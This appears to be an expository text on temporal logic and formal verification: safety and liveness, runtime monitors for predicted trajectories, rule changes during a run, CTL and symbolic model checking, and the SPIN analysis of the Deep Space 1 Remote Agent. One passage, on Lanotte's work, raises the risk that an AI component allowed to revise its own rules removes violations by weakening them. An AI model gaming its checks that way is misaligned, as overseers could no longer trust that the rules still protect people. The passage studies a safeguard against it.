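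Their proof uses topology, following an observation by Gordon Plotkin, but the construction is short enough to check directly. Given any property P, let C be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies P. C contains P. It is also a safety property, because any run outside C has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in P, so every run with that beginning is outside C. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or not in C. A run in both C and L must be in P, so P is the conjunction of C and L.

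It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation of α falls outside C and is therefore in L.

For "until", the two parts are already familiar:

p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q

By definition, p U q implies both p W q and F q. Conversely, suppose p W q and F q are both true. Then either p U q is true or p is true at every position. In the second case, q is true at some position because F q is true, and p is true at all positions before it, so p U q is true.

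The safety part, p W q, is the set C of the proof. The liveness part, F q, is stricter than the proof's L, which also contains every run that has already broken p W q. F q is easier to read than L, and combining either one with p W q gives the same requirement, so a requirement can have more than one liveness part.

The split separates what the robot's designers can guarantee (stopped W ¬person_near) from what depends on the pedestrian (F ¬person_near). The two parts also need different proofs. Alpern and Schneider note that a safety proof uses an invariant, whereas a liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink forever, so the awaited event must happen.

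A second theorem in the same paper is a warning against dismissing liveness properties as irrelevant to accidents. Whenever there are at least two possible states, every property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties. Consider these two requirements:

- G ¬collision ∨ FG stopped
- G ¬collision ∨ FG moving

No finite trace violates either formula, because even after a collision the robot could stop forever or move forever. Testing each formula separately on a log would therefore never report a problem. The robot cannot both stop forever and move forever, so a run that satisfies both formulas has no collision.

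### Rules that apply to predicted futures

Robots that plan ahead offer another use for duties that begin and end. Many controllers generate a number of possible trajectories for the next few seconds and choose one. Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, proposes a logic called SplitLTL for discarding the unacceptable ones. A rule is a pair

(φ_past, φ_future)

in which φ_past has only past operators and φ_future only future ones. It is true at a given moment when φ_past is false or φ_future is true, which makes it equivalent to φ_past → φ_future. The monitor evaluates φ_past on what has actually happened, and φ_future on each of the predicted continuations. The rules themselves never change, but the history decides which of them apply at the moment.

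A safety rule for a drone can combine a past condition with a future requirement. The past condition ¬landed S warning uses the operator S ("since") and is true if there has been a low-battery warning and the drone has not landed since. When this condition is true, the rule can require G in_reach, meaning that a landing site stays within reach. Before the warning, the rule allows any trajectory. Afterwards, it rejects a trajectory that continues to a distant waypoint and accepts one that heads home. It also accepts one that circles above the landing site, because it does not require the drone to land.

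F landed is a poor choice for the future part because the predictions are finite and may end before the drone can land. If they cover 30 seconds and the drone is 40 seconds from the landing site, F landed is false on all of them, including the one in which the drone flies straight home. A liveness requirement checked on a finite prediction becomes a requirement to meet the goal before the prediction ends.

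Past operators add no expressive power to LTL when a run is judged from its beginning. Ulus points out that this result does not carry over to a monitor whose "now" moves along with the drone, which is why SplitLTL keeps both past and future operators. Past operators also take little computation to evaluate, because a past-time monitor updates its memory with each new observation and never rereads the history. For the predictions, Ulus reverses the formula and feeds each trajectory to the same type of monitor from its last state back to the present, much as in the backwards hand evaluation of F stopped.

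Speed matters because a controller may produce thousands of predictions, each with hundreds of states, in every control cycle. Ulus reports that Reelay, the underlying software library, takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. At 100 nanoseconds, one monitor would need 30 milliseconds to check 1,000 predictions of 300 states each, which is acceptable for some controllers and too slow for others. Ulus describes an architecture but reports no experiment with SplitLTL itself, so it is not yet known how well the filtering works on a real vehicle. The filter also depends entirely on the predictor, so a trajectory that wrongly leaves out a pedestrian can pass every rule. If the filter rejects all the trajectories, some other component has to decide what to do.

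### Replacing a rule during a run

In all these cases, the rule was written before the run began. When a rule is replaced during a run, the old rule may have created obligations that are still unfulfilled. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) discusses a controller that obeys G(request → F grant) and receives an update after a request but before the grant. If the new software starts with no record of the request, the requester may wait forever, even though the new software satisfies its own specification.

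LiveLTL evaluates the run against both specifications. The new formula applies from the switch onwards. The old formula creates no new obligations after the switch, but the new software must fulfil any still pending, provided they can be completed in finite time. The "always" parts of the old formula stop at the switch, while pending "next", "eventually" and "until" parts carry over. If a request arrives at step 3 and is still ungranted when the switch happens at step 5, the new software must grant it. It need not grant a request made at step 6 unless the new formula requires it.

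This works well for promises and less well for prohibitions. LiveLTL treats W like "always", because a duty under W may last forever. Suppose an update arrives after a technician has pressed start but before done. Under LiveLTL's rules, the pending motors_off W done lapses when the new specification takes effect. Unless that specification restates the duty, the motors may turn while the technician's hands are in the machine. If the engineer had written motors_off U done, the duty would have carried over in full, but no controller can guarantee that formula because it requires the technician to finish.

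In ordinary LTL, p U q and (p W q) ∧ F q are the same requirement. In LiveLTL, if an update arrives while the duty is pending, p U q still requires p to hold until q comes, whereas (p W q) ∧ F q requires only that q comes. Finkbeiner and colleagues define the handover on the syntax of the old formula, so two engineers who wrote equivalent rules can be left with different requirements after the same update.

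They also used a program that tries to construct the new software to test whether suitable software exists. Software that could take over at any moment existed for all nine updates between robot missions, such as a change from visiting each location once to patrolling them all forever. It did not exist for four of twelve updates taken from a competition for programs that construct software automatically. One of the four changed a controller that may grant access only on request. At certain moments the old specification still required a grant that would have been unrequested under the new one. Even in these four cases the update was possible at some moments, so an operator could wait for one of them.

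Designers can also specify the handover themselves. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) covers drone missions that change in flight and adds a separate safety formula for the transition. The simplest version requires either the old specification or the new one to be in force at all times. Once the request to switch arrives, the drone must also eventually make the change. The technician's lock would fit naturally in a transition formula, which could require that if maintenance is under way at the switch, the motors stay off until it is done. In *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), an operator edits the rules of a running system by adding a requirement with "and" or an alternative with "or". Adding with "and" keeps every existing requirement in place, but adding with "or" can let the system skip an existing requirement by satisfying the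 alternative.

A similar choice arises when a monitor evaluates a duty that spans a rule change. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, argues that each duty should keep the version of the rule under which it arose. In his counterexample, an event at time 0 requires a response exactly one time unit later. The required response is v under the old rule and w under the new one. At time 1, v happens and w does not. If the monitor applies whichever rule is active at the end, the duty succeeds if the old rule is still in place and fails if somebody has just replaced it, although the system did the same thing both times. If the duty keeps its original version of the rule, it succeeds in both cases.

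Lanotte studies rules that an AI component proposes to revise while the system runs, for example in a hospital where the usual delay between an alarm and a response has changed. A component that may rewrite its own rules can remove violations by weakening the rules, so his framework fixes part of each rule in advance. Certain protected events must always trigger the duty to respond, and every successful response must include a protected part.

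As the paper's title suggests, this is not enough. Suppose that a revised rule requires a timely response to 90% of alarms, and that 50 out of 1,000 alarms are critical. If staff respond in time to 940 of the 950 routine alarms and to 10 of the 50 critical ones, the overall rate is 95% and the rule looks well supported, but four out of five critical alarms get no timely response. Lanotte proposes testing the revised rule on new data before it takes effect, separately for all events and for the protected ones. This slows revision, because if one alarm in twenty is critical, collecting a given number of critical cases takes about twenty times as many alarms. His experiments use synthetic data, and the statistical guarantee covers the cases observed before the change. Extending it to later cases requires assuming that conditions stay stable, and that assumption needs its own support in a system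 that needed a new rule because conditions had changed.

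## Checking every run of a sequential circuit

Lanotte's test checks a revised rule only against recorded events. If a system has finitely many states, a program can instead examine every possible run before anyone switches the system on. Some of the first demonstrations, in the 1980s, used sequential circuits, which are electronic circuits with memory.

The output of a circuit without memory, such as one that adds two numbers, depends only on its present input, and propositional logic ("and", "or", "not") describes it completely. In a sequential circuit the output also depends on what the circuit has stored. Consider a lamp with one push button, where each press switches the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. At any moment the button may be pressed or not and the lamp may be on or off. All four combinations occur in a working lamp, so no propositional formula about a single moment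 can tell it from a broken one. The rule has to relate each state to the next:

G(press → (X on ↔ ¬on)) ∧ G(¬press → (X on ↔ on))

Here ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false.

Engineers mostly tested sequential circuits by simulation or with prototypes. In *Automatic Verification of Sequential Circuits Using Temporal Logic*, Browne, Clarke and colleagues (1986) considered both methods slow and not very reliable. They credit Gregor Bochmann as probably the first to describe circuits in temporal logic, in 1982, and Yonatan Malachi and Susan Owicki with finding further operators needed to describe circuits. There was still no efficient way for a machine to do the checking.

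### Formulas about all runs or some run

They used model checking, an automatic test of whether every run of a model satisfies a formula. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed it in the United States in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method in France. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) say that colleagues at first found the idea confusing. Logicians who studied programs usually asked whether a formula was true in any model at all, and few thought it interesting to ask whether it was true in one particular model. But a design is one particular model, and the question of whether a formula is true in it turned out to take much less computation to answer.

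The usual form of the algorithm comes from Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986). Its specifications are in computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas are true or false of a state. From any state, the possible runs branch out like a tree. Every temporal operator in CTL comes directly after A, for all runs that start in the state, or E, for at least one of them:

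- AX f: f is true in every next state. EX f: f is true in some next state.
- A[f U g]: f U g is true of every run from here. E[f U g]: it is true of some run from here.
- AF f: every run from here reaches a state where f is true. EF f: some run does.
- AG f: f is true in every state of every run from here. EG f: f is true in every state of some run from here.

As in LTL, U is enough to define F and G. AF f stands for A[true U f] and EF f for E[true U f], while AG f stands for ¬EF¬f and EG f for ¬AF¬f. The model is a transition system like the delivery robot's, with a finite set of states S and a transition relation R that gives every state at least one successor.

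The algorithm marks each state with the parts of the formula that are true there. It starts with the shortest parts, so the marks it needs for each longer part are already in place.

1. For ¬f and f ∧ g, it reads the marks the state already has.
2. For EX f, it marks a state if at least one successor has the mark f. For AX f, all the successors must have it.
3. For E[f U g], it marks every state with g. It then works backwards along the transitions, marking each state with f that has a marked successor, until there is nothing left to add.
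4. For A[f U g], it searches forwards. A state with g succeeds, and a state with neither f nor g fails. A state with f alone succeeds only if all its successors succeed. If the search comes back to a state it is still examining, it has found a loop on which g never comes, and that state fails.

For each part of the formula, the algorithm handles every state and every transition at most a fixed number of times. Its running time is therefore proportional to

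length(f) × (|S| + |R|),

where |S| and |R| are the numbers of states and transitions. Take a formula of length 10 and a graph with 1,000 states and 5,000 transitions. Leaving constant factors aside, the algorithm needs about 60,000 steps. Clarke and Emerson's first version had a bound that grew with the square of the graph's size, which would be 360 million here.

CTL checking is this fast because each operator must have its own A or E. Clarke and colleagues show that CTL*, which drops this rule, is much harder to check, with no known polynomial-time algorithm. LTL formulas need a different method, based on automata, whose running time is linear in the size of the graph but can be exponential in the size of the formula.

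### A machine interlock

Suppose an interlock controls when a factory press may move. The interlock has four states, each with a proposition of the same name, and it starts in idle.

- From idle it can stay in idle or go to requested.
- From requested it goes to moving.
- From moving it goes to idle or to fault.
- From fault it can only stay in fault.

The first requirement is AG(requested → AF moving), meaning that every request leads to movement. The set of states where AF moving is true starts with moving and grows by repeatedly adding states whose successors are all in the set. This adds requested, whose only successor is moving. It does not add fault, nor does it add idle, where the press may stay forever. The implication is true in all four states, since AF moving is true in requested and the other three states contain no request. No run can leave these four states, so the formula holds.

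The second requirement is AG EF idle, which means that the interlock can return to idle from every state it can reach. No LTL formula can express this. To find the states where EF idle is true, we start with idle and repeatedly add every state with at least one successor in the set. This adds moving and then requested, but never fault.

| State | AF moving | requested → AF moving | EF idle | AG EF idle |
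|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | false | true | true | false |
| requested | true | true | true | false |
| moving | true | true | true | false |
| fault | false | true | false | false |

The last column is false everywhere because fault is reachable from every state. As a counterexample, a model checker can return the path idle, requested, moving, fault. EF idle is easily seen to be false in fault, because the only transition from fault is back to itself. In a larger graph, the path alone would not be a complete explanation, because EF idle is false in the last state only if no run from there reaches idle, and a single run cannot prove that.

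Counterexamples became one of the main reasons for using model checkers. The early program EMC did not produce them. Clarke recalls in the lecture that Michael Browne added the feature to a successor in 1984. According to the lecture, most programs are wrong when first checked. A method that locates the error is therefore more useful than one that merely fails to find a proof.

### Fairness

An engineer can repair the interlock by adding a reset step from fault to idle. The fault state still has its step to itself. EF idle is then true in all four states, so AG EF idle holds.

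AF idle, which requires that the press *will* return to idle, is still false in fault. The counterexample is the run that stays in fault forever because nobody presses reset. If a technician at the factory always comes eventually, this run is unrealistic, and the engineer can exclude it with a fairness assumption, an assumption that certain events happen infinitely often. Here, ¬fault is assumed to be true infinitely often. A run that satisfies this assumption cannot stay in fault forever, and the only way out leads to idle, so AF idle becomes true in fault.

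CTL has no formula for "on all fair runs, q eventually holds". Clarke and colleagues therefore changed the meaning of A and E so that they refer only to runs on which every fairness condition is true infinitely often. To find such runs, the algorithm looks for groups of states in which the system can keep revisiting every state forever. A group is fair if it contains, for each condition, at least one state where that condition is true. A fair run exists from any state that can reach a fair group. To check AF idle, the algorithm deletes the idle states, as Pnueli's procedure for eventualities did, and looks for a fair group among the rest. In the repaired interlock, the only loop left is from fault to itself, which is not fair, so no fair run avoids idle. The running time is now also proportional to the number of fairness conditions.

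A fairness assumption can also hide a defect. Suppose the engineer makes the same assumption about the original interlock, which has no reset:

| Interlock | AG EF idle, starting in idle | AF idle, starting in fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original | false | false |
| With the reset step | true | false |
| With the reset step and the fairness assumption | true | true |
| Original with the fairness assumption | true | true |

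In the last row, a run that enters fault can never leave, so the run is not fair and the checker ignores it. AF idle is true in fault only because no fair run starts there. The fairness assumption has excluded exactly the runs in which the press breaks down permanently.

The main example in the 1986 paper, the alternating bit protocol, shows how much an assumption can contribute to a result. The protocol sends messages over a channel that may lose or garble them, and adds a bit to each message so that the receiver can recognise duplicates. The model has 251 states. Its three requirements are that sending and receiving alternate, that a transmitted 1 arrives as a 1, and that a transmitted 0 arrives as a 0. All three failed at first, because the channel could lose the same message every time the sender repeated it. They all held once the team assumed that the protocol infinitely often reaches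 both the point of sending a new message and the point of having received one. This assumption already includes the claim that messages keep arriving, so the check added only that they arrive in the right order and with the right content.

### From a circuit to a graph

To apply the algorithm to circuits, Browne and colleagues needed the state graph of each circuit, and they built two programs to produce it.

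One program simulates the circuit from a list of its gates, transistors and resistors. It starts from a state the user supplies, calculates the value at every connection point one gate delay later, and records the result as a successor. It does this for each input that could arrive at that moment, then repeats the process for each new state until no new states appear. It keeps a table of the states it has found, so that it never records the same combination of values as two states. Some values may be unknown at the start, and a formula counts as true only if it is true whatever those values turn out to be.

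The graph depends on two assumptions. The first is that each input changes only when the user has specified that it may. A circuit only has to work when its surroundings use it properly, and letting every input change at every moment would produce an enormous number of states. For example, the queue circuit described below has an input Init that resets it. Init starts at 1 and may change only when Init ∧ stable is true, where stable means that the circuit can remain as it is. Init must therefore stay at 1 until the circuit has settled. Once Init drops to 0, it can never rise again, because Init ∧ stable is then false.

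The second assumption is that all gates and transistors take equally long to switch. Real switching times differ, so a circuit may pass the check and still fail because one gate is slower than another. Browne and colleagues recommended the check for debugging circuits, perhaps before a more thorough and demanding analysis.

### A spurious request in a published design

Their first circuit was a queue element from a chapter by Charles Seitz in a 1980 textbook on chip design. The element has no clock and passes data between units that work at varying speeds. Neighbouring units coordinate by changing the voltage on two wires, req and ack. Any change of req, up or down, is a request, and the neighbour acknowledges it by changing ack to the same value. A request is therefore outstanding exactly when the two wires differ.

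The team wrote a sample of requirements, not a complete specification. In the formulas below, full means that the queue's single storage cell contains data, and load is the signal that puts data into it. In CTL, A[f W g] stands for ¬E[¬g U (¬f ∧ ¬g)], which means that on every run, f holds until g becomes true, or forever if g never does.

| Formula | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AG(req → A[req W ack]) | A raised request wire stays up until ack is up | Safety |
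| AG(ack → A[ack W ¬req]) | A raised acknowledgement stays up until req is down | Safety |
| AG((req ∧ ¬ack) → AF ack) | The neighbour eventually acknowledges the request | Liveness |
| AG(¬full → A[(ReqOut ↔ AckOut) W ¬(ReqIn ↔ AckIn)]) | An empty queue makes no output request before an input request arrives | Safety |
| AG((¬(ReqIn ↔ AckIn) ∧ ¬full) → AF load) | If a request is waiting and the cell is empty, the queue loads the data | Liveness |

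The first three formulas apply on both the input and output sides, with matching formulas for a lowered wire. The third needs a fairness assumption because a full queue cannot acknowledge new data until the unit on its output side takes the old data, and the queue cannot force that unit to act. The team therefore assumed that ReqOut ↔ AckOut is true infinitely often.

The graph had 152 states. Every requirement held except the fourth, for which the counterexample showed the queue making two output requests after a single input request. The cause was a race between two signals. When the neighbour acknowledges the first output request, the change on AckOut passes through three inverters, gates that swap 0 and 1, before it can affect ReqOut. A transistor should have blocked the change by then, but the signal that switches the transistor off has to pass through four gates. The change therefore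 gets through and switches ReqOut, which makes a second request because any change on ReqOut counts as a new one.

Both values of ReqOut are allowed, so the only error is that it changes once too often. Adding two inverters makes the faster path five gates long, and two are needed because one would invert the signal. The corrected circuit met all the requirements.

The correction is less certain to work in a real chip. Seitz's design rules require only that no three gates in a row are faster than any two. Equal delays satisfy this rule, so an error found under equal delays is also an error under the design rules. But a circuit with no error under equal delays may still have one under the design rules. Suppose gates take between 1.0 and 1.4 nanoseconds. Three fast gates then take 3.0 nanoseconds and two slow ones 2.8, so the rule is satisfied. But five fast gates take 5.0 nanoseconds and four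 slow ones 5.6, so if the two signals start together, the race could still go wrong. Browne and colleagues said they had not checked the corrected circuit under the design rules and did not know whether the original error would make a real circuit fail.

### A traffic controller that stopped all traffic

The second program builds the model checker's state graph without simulation. Engineers often design a circuit as a finite-state machine before they choose any gates, so Browne and colleagues created SML, a small programming language for such machines. The program compiles SML into the state graph, and other tools can turn the same machine into hardware.

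Their example controls a crossing between a two-way north–south highway and a one-way road going east. Sensors N, S and E detect cars, and the outputs N-Go, S-Go and E-Go let them cross. No car may turn. The requirements included:

- AG ¬(E-Go ∧ (N-Go ∨ S-Go)): cross traffic never gets permission at the same time.
- AG((N ∧ ¬N-Go) → AF N-Go), and the same for S and E: every waiting car eventually gets to cross.
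- EF(N-Go ∧ S-Go): northern and southern traffic can cross together.

The last requirement rules out a needlessly cautious design that lets only one car through at a time. It uses E because the two streams must be able to cross together but need not always do so. A fairness assumption for each direction excludes drivers who enter the crossing and stay there forever.

The program used two locks. North–south traffic held one while it was in the crossing, eastbound traffic held the other, and neither stream could enter while the other's lock was on. The compiler turned the program into a machine with 43 states. The checker needed a separate copy of each state for each of the eight combinations of sensor values, or 344 states in total.

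The controller passed the tests for collisions and simultaneous traffic, but a car from the north could wait forever. In the counterexample, cars from the north and the south leave the crossing at the same moment while a car from the east waits. Each departing car is supposed to release the north–south lock unless the other stream is still crossing. At that instant both permissions are still on, so neither car releases the lock. The car from the east has already set its own lock and waits for the north–south lock to open, while the next cars from the north and south wait for the lock it set, so none of them can ever move.

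The deadlock never causes a collision, so the controller would have satisfied a specification containing only the first requirement. The assumption about drivers does not rule out the deadlock, because no car is standing in the crossing. To fix the program, the team changed two lines so that a car also releases the lock if the car from the opposite direction is just leaving. The corrected controller had 31 states, or 248 with the sensor values, and satisfied all five formulas the team tested.

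The team ran the checks on a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from the late 1970s. For the corrected controller, the program used about 8.7 seconds of processor time before it began checking the first formula, and another 1.8 seconds to check all five. Compiling the first version into its 344 states had taken about 40 seconds. Building the graph already took longer than checking it, and the team thought the method was probably impractical for large circuits. They had also checked only a queue with one storage cell, so the results do not prove anything about queues with two or more.

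### State explosion

The running time is linear in the size of the graph, but the graph can grow exponentially with the size of the system. If n components have m states each and work independently, the system can have mⁿ states. Ten of the interlocks above have 4¹⁰ combined states, about a million. Twenty have 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion. Data has the same effect, since an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states. This growth is called state explosion. According to the Turing lecture, a program that stores each state separately can handle around a million states.

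In the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker need not store states one at a time. If a state consists of bits, a formula about the bits can describe a whole set of states. Suppose each of the twenty interlocks uses two bits, a and b, with 00 for idle, 01 for requested, 10 for moving and 11 for fault. No interlock has a fault in 3²⁰ of the possible states, about 3.5 billion. The formula for this set requires only that, for each interlock, a and b are not both 1.

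McMillan stored such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a data structure that Randal Bryant had developed. A BDD is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits. For the set without faults, the first question is whether a is 1 in the first interlock. If it is, the next question is whether b is also 1, which would put the state outside the set. If either answer is no, the chart continues with the second interlock. Forty questions, two per interlock, describe all 3.5 billion states.

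The marking algorithm can work on these sets directly, handling a whole set in each round. For AF moving, it starts with the empty set and repeatedly computes the set of states in which moving is true or all successors belong to the previous set. On one interlock this gives {moving}, then {requested, moving}, then the same set again, so the algorithm stops. Once the order of the questions is fixed, every set has exactly one BDD, so the program can quickly check whether a round has changed the set.

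Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) put their result in the subtitle of *Symbolic model checking: 10²⁰ states and beyond*. Visiting that many states one by one, at a million per second, would take about three million years. Later refinements at Carnegie Mellon raised the number of states that could be checked to more than 10¹²⁰.

A large number of states does not necessarily make a circuit hard to check. The longer journal version, *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992), explains that a system with many components often has a regular structure, which makes its state graph far less complicated than the number of states suggests. The method exploits that regularity, so a small irregular circuit can be harder to check than a huge regular one. The size of a BDD can also depend heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. A BDD for "these two 20-bit numbers are equal"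 has 62 nodes if it tests the bits in matching pairs. If it tests all of the first number before any of the second, it must distinguish about a million possible first numbers, which takes more than three million nodes. For the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers, no order avoids exponential growth.

The method nevertheless found errors that experts had missed. The most prominent use of McMillan's program SMV was on Futurebus+, an IEEE standard for connecting processors and memory. Processors keep local copies of data from shared memory, and the standard included a protocol to prevent them from working with conflicting copies. The protocol's designers had relied on informal checks for years. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote a precise model of the protocol, and SMV found several errors and potential errors in it. Clarke, Grumberg and Long wrote in *Verification Tools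 for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that they believed this was the first time an automatic tool had found errors in an IEEE standard.

### Temporal assertions in chip design

By the time of the Turing lecture, chip makers were using model checking routinely, though often in a different form. Clarke and colleagues judged in 2009 that bounded model checking was probably the most widely used technique for hardware. It returns to propositional logic by giving every bit a separate variable for each step. To look for a run of k steps on which p never happens, the program writes one long propositional formula with three parts:

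- the first state is a starting state, and each later state follows from the one before;
- the last state has a transition back to itself or to an earlier state;
- p is false in every state.

A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make the formula true, and any solution is a counterexample to F p. The original interlock has a one-step counterexample to F moving, because the press can stay in idle and repeat that step forever. If there is no solution, either the property holds or the shortest counterexample is longer than k steps. A large enough k would determine which is true, but it is hard to calculate how large k must be.

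The lecture gives an example of a circuit with 9,510 latches, each storing one bit, and 9,499 inputs. The latches alone have 2⁹⁵¹⁰ possible combinations of values. The propositional formula had about four million variables, and the solver took 69 seconds to find the shortest error, which was 37 steps long. Such a search can handle circuits this large because it only has to find one bad run, while proving that there is none remains much harder.

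Pure LTL and CTL are awkward for everyday work, and LTL cannot express that something is true at every second clock cycle, whatever happens in between. Companies and standards bodies therefore developed larger languages, including PSL, an IEEE standard. Chip designers now commonly write their assertions in PSL or in SystemVerilog's assertion language, often next to the circuit description. In SystemVerilog, `req |-> ##[1:3] ack` means that an acknowledgement follows each request after one to three clock cycles. The equivalent LTL formula is G(req → (X ack ∨ XX ack ∨ XXX ack)). Designers can use the same SystemVerilog line in simulation, which checks it only on the simulated runs, and in a model checker, which checks it on every possible run.

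Hardware is also easier to model than software, because a circuit description translates fairly directly into an exact finite-state model. Clarke and colleagues think this probably explains why model checking succeeded so early for hardware. With software, somebody must first define what every construct of the programming language means, then leave out enough detail to make the model small. Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2009 that nobody yet knew how to build a faithful model of software and hardware together at the level of detail usual for either alone.

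## Checking the software of an autonomous spacecraft

In 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center spent six weeks manually building a model of part of the Remote Agent, an AI system that was to control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Using the model, they found an error that let a program go to sleep just as the event it should react to arrived. Two years later, the same kind of error in another part of the software stopped the Remote Agent in flight.

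### The plan executive

Spacecraft operators normally write a detailed sequence of timed commands for each activity. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) describes a spacecraft whose operators send it goals instead, and whose onboard software works out the commands. A planner produced the plan and an executive carried it out. A diagnosis program called Livingstone inferred the spacecraft's state and recommended repairs.

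The executive ran many tasks concurrently, and they could conflict. One task might need the camera on while another tried to turn it off. To prevent this, a task first had to enter the property it needed, such as "the camera is on", in a lock table. A separate database recorded which properties held on board. A property counted as broken if a task had locked and achieved it but it no longer held, for example, because a switch had failed.

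A background task called the daemon looked for broken properties by comparing the lock table with the database. It slept most of the time and woke whenever either changed. If it found a broken property, it had to interrupt the tasks that depended on that property.

### From Lisp to SPIN

The group wanted to check this part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs that accepts formulas in LTL. The executive was written in Lisp, which SPIN does not accept. SPIN's input language, PROMELA, describes a fixed or growing set of processes that share variables and exchange messages. The model must have finitely many states for SPIN to examine them all.

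*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that about 3,000 lines of Lisp were modeled in 500 lines of PROMELA. The model kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and included only a few tasks and properties. Building it took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. Checking it took about a week, or less than a week according to their colleague Pecheur's slides, *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*.

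The group checked two requirements:

- Release: a task releases all its locks before it terminates.
- Abort: if a property is broken, all the tasks that rely on it eventually terminate, either by themselves or because the daemon aborts them.

The first is an invariant, and the group wrote it as an assertion at the end of each task. The second is a response formula,

G(property_broken → F tasks_informed).

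SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and no check took more than about 20 seconds or 7 megabytes of memory. The checks revealed five errors. One violated the release requirement and three violated the abort requirement. The fifth was a harmless inefficiency in which some code ran twice. Havelund and colleagues call only the first four "classical concurrency errors", although summaries of the study usually report five concurrency errors.

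The release error involved a narrow gap of this kind. The programmers had arranged for a task to release its locks if the daemon interrupted it, but they had not protected the releasing code itself. If a property broke while a task was releasing its lock on that property, the daemon could interrupt the release, and the task would terminate with the lock still in place.

### An event that arrives too early

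One of the three abort errors was in the daemon. The database or the lock table could change while the daemon was busy, so the programmers gave each kind of event a counter. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the current count with the one it had stored. If the count had changed, it ran its loop again.

In the following run, a task has locked the property "the camera is on", and seven events have occurred so far. The camera and the numbers are illustrative, but the steps occur in the same order as in SPIN's counterexample.

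| Step | What happens | Current count | Stored count | Daemon | Property broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The daemon checks the lock table and finds it consistent | 7 | 7 | awake | no |
| 1 | The daemon compares the counts and decides to sleep | 7 | 7 | awake | no |
| 2 | The camera fails and the database signals an event | 8 | 7 | awake | yes |
| 3, then repeated | The daemon goes to sleep and stays asleep | 8 | 7 | asleep | yes |

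The formula allows each of these states, since a property may be broken for a while before the tasks are informed, and a sleeping daemon is normal. The order of the steps causes the fault. If the camera had failed before step 1, the daemon's comparison would have shown that 8 differs from 7, and the daemon would have checked again. If it had failed after step 3, the signal would have woken the daemon. At step 2 the daemon is already committed to sleeping but is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect on it.

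The two counts still differ after step 3, which is enough to detect the error, but the daemon that compares them is asleep. Any later event would wake it, and it would then detect the broken camera as well. The formula is therefore false only on a run with no further events, and a log of the first hour could not show that none would come later.

Havelund and colleagues suggested enclosing the comparison and the step that puts the daemon to sleep in a single critical section, which is code that the scheduler may not interrupt. Any event then comes either before the comparison or after the daemon is asleep, and the program handles both cases correctly.

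### How SPIN finds a violating run

SPIN checks an LTL formula by searching for a run of the model that satisfies the formula's negation. If there is no such run, every run satisfies the formula.

The search uses a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence of states one by one. Some of the machine's own states are marked as accepting. The machine may have a choice of moves, and it accepts a sequence if some series of choices takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *Alternating Automata and Program Verification*, sets out the method in four steps:

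1. Negate the formula φ.
2. Build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying ¬φ.
3. Combine the automaton with the model, so that each combined state is a pair consisting of a model state and an automaton state.
4. Search the pairs for a cycle that the system can reach from the start and that contains an accepting state.

A cycle is enough because there are only finitely many pairs, so a run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must return to one of them.

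Consider G(request → F served), which has the same form as the abort requirement. The model has three states:

- idle, where neither proposition is true. The system can stay there or go to waiting.
- waiting, where request is true. The system can stay there or go to done.
- done, where served is true. The system goes back to idle.

The negation of the formula is F(request ∧ G ¬served), which means that at some point there is a request and nothing is served from then on. An automaton for it needs only two states, q₀ and an accepting state q₁. It starts in q₀ and can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a state with a request that is not being served, it may instead move to q₁, to test whether that request is never served. It stays in q₁ as long as served is false. If it reads a state in which served is true, it has no move, and that run fails.

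The combined search starts at (idle, q₀). In each pair, the automaton has yet to read the model state.

| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| (idle, q₀) | (idle, q₀), (waiting, q₀) |
| (waiting, q₀) | (waiting, q₀), (done, q₀), (waiting, q₁), (done, q₁) |
| (done, q₀) | (idle, q₀) |
| (waiting, q₁) | (waiting, q₁), (done, q₁) |
| (done, q₁) | none |

The sixth pair, (idle, q₁), is unreachable. The pair (waiting, q₁) is accepting and leads back to itself, so the search finds an accepting cycle there. The counterexample is the run that starts in idle and then stays in waiting forever.

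Suppose an engineer repairs the model by removing the step from waiting to itself. The system can then reach only (done, q₀) and (done, q₁) from (waiting, q₀). The second is a dead end, and (waiting, q₁) is no longer reachable. There is no accepting cycle, so the formula is true on every run.

The automaton can have up to 2^O(|φ|) states for a formula of length |φ|, and the search takes time proportional to the number of pairs and the steps between them. The total is

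O(|P| × 2^O(|φ|)),

where |P| is the size of the model. Vardi considers this reasonable because specifications are usually short. It also explains why the method negates the formula and not the automaton. Building an automaton for φ and then constructing its complement could cost a second exponential.

SPIN generates the pairs only as the search reaches them. It also uses partial-order reduction to save work on concurrent programs. Three tasks of ten steps each can interleave in about 5.6 trillion orders. If the steps of one task do not affect the other tasks or the truth of the formula, every order gives the same result, so SPIN can check just one. The order did matter for the daemon, because the camera's failure changed the count that the daemon had just read.

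### The deadlock in flight

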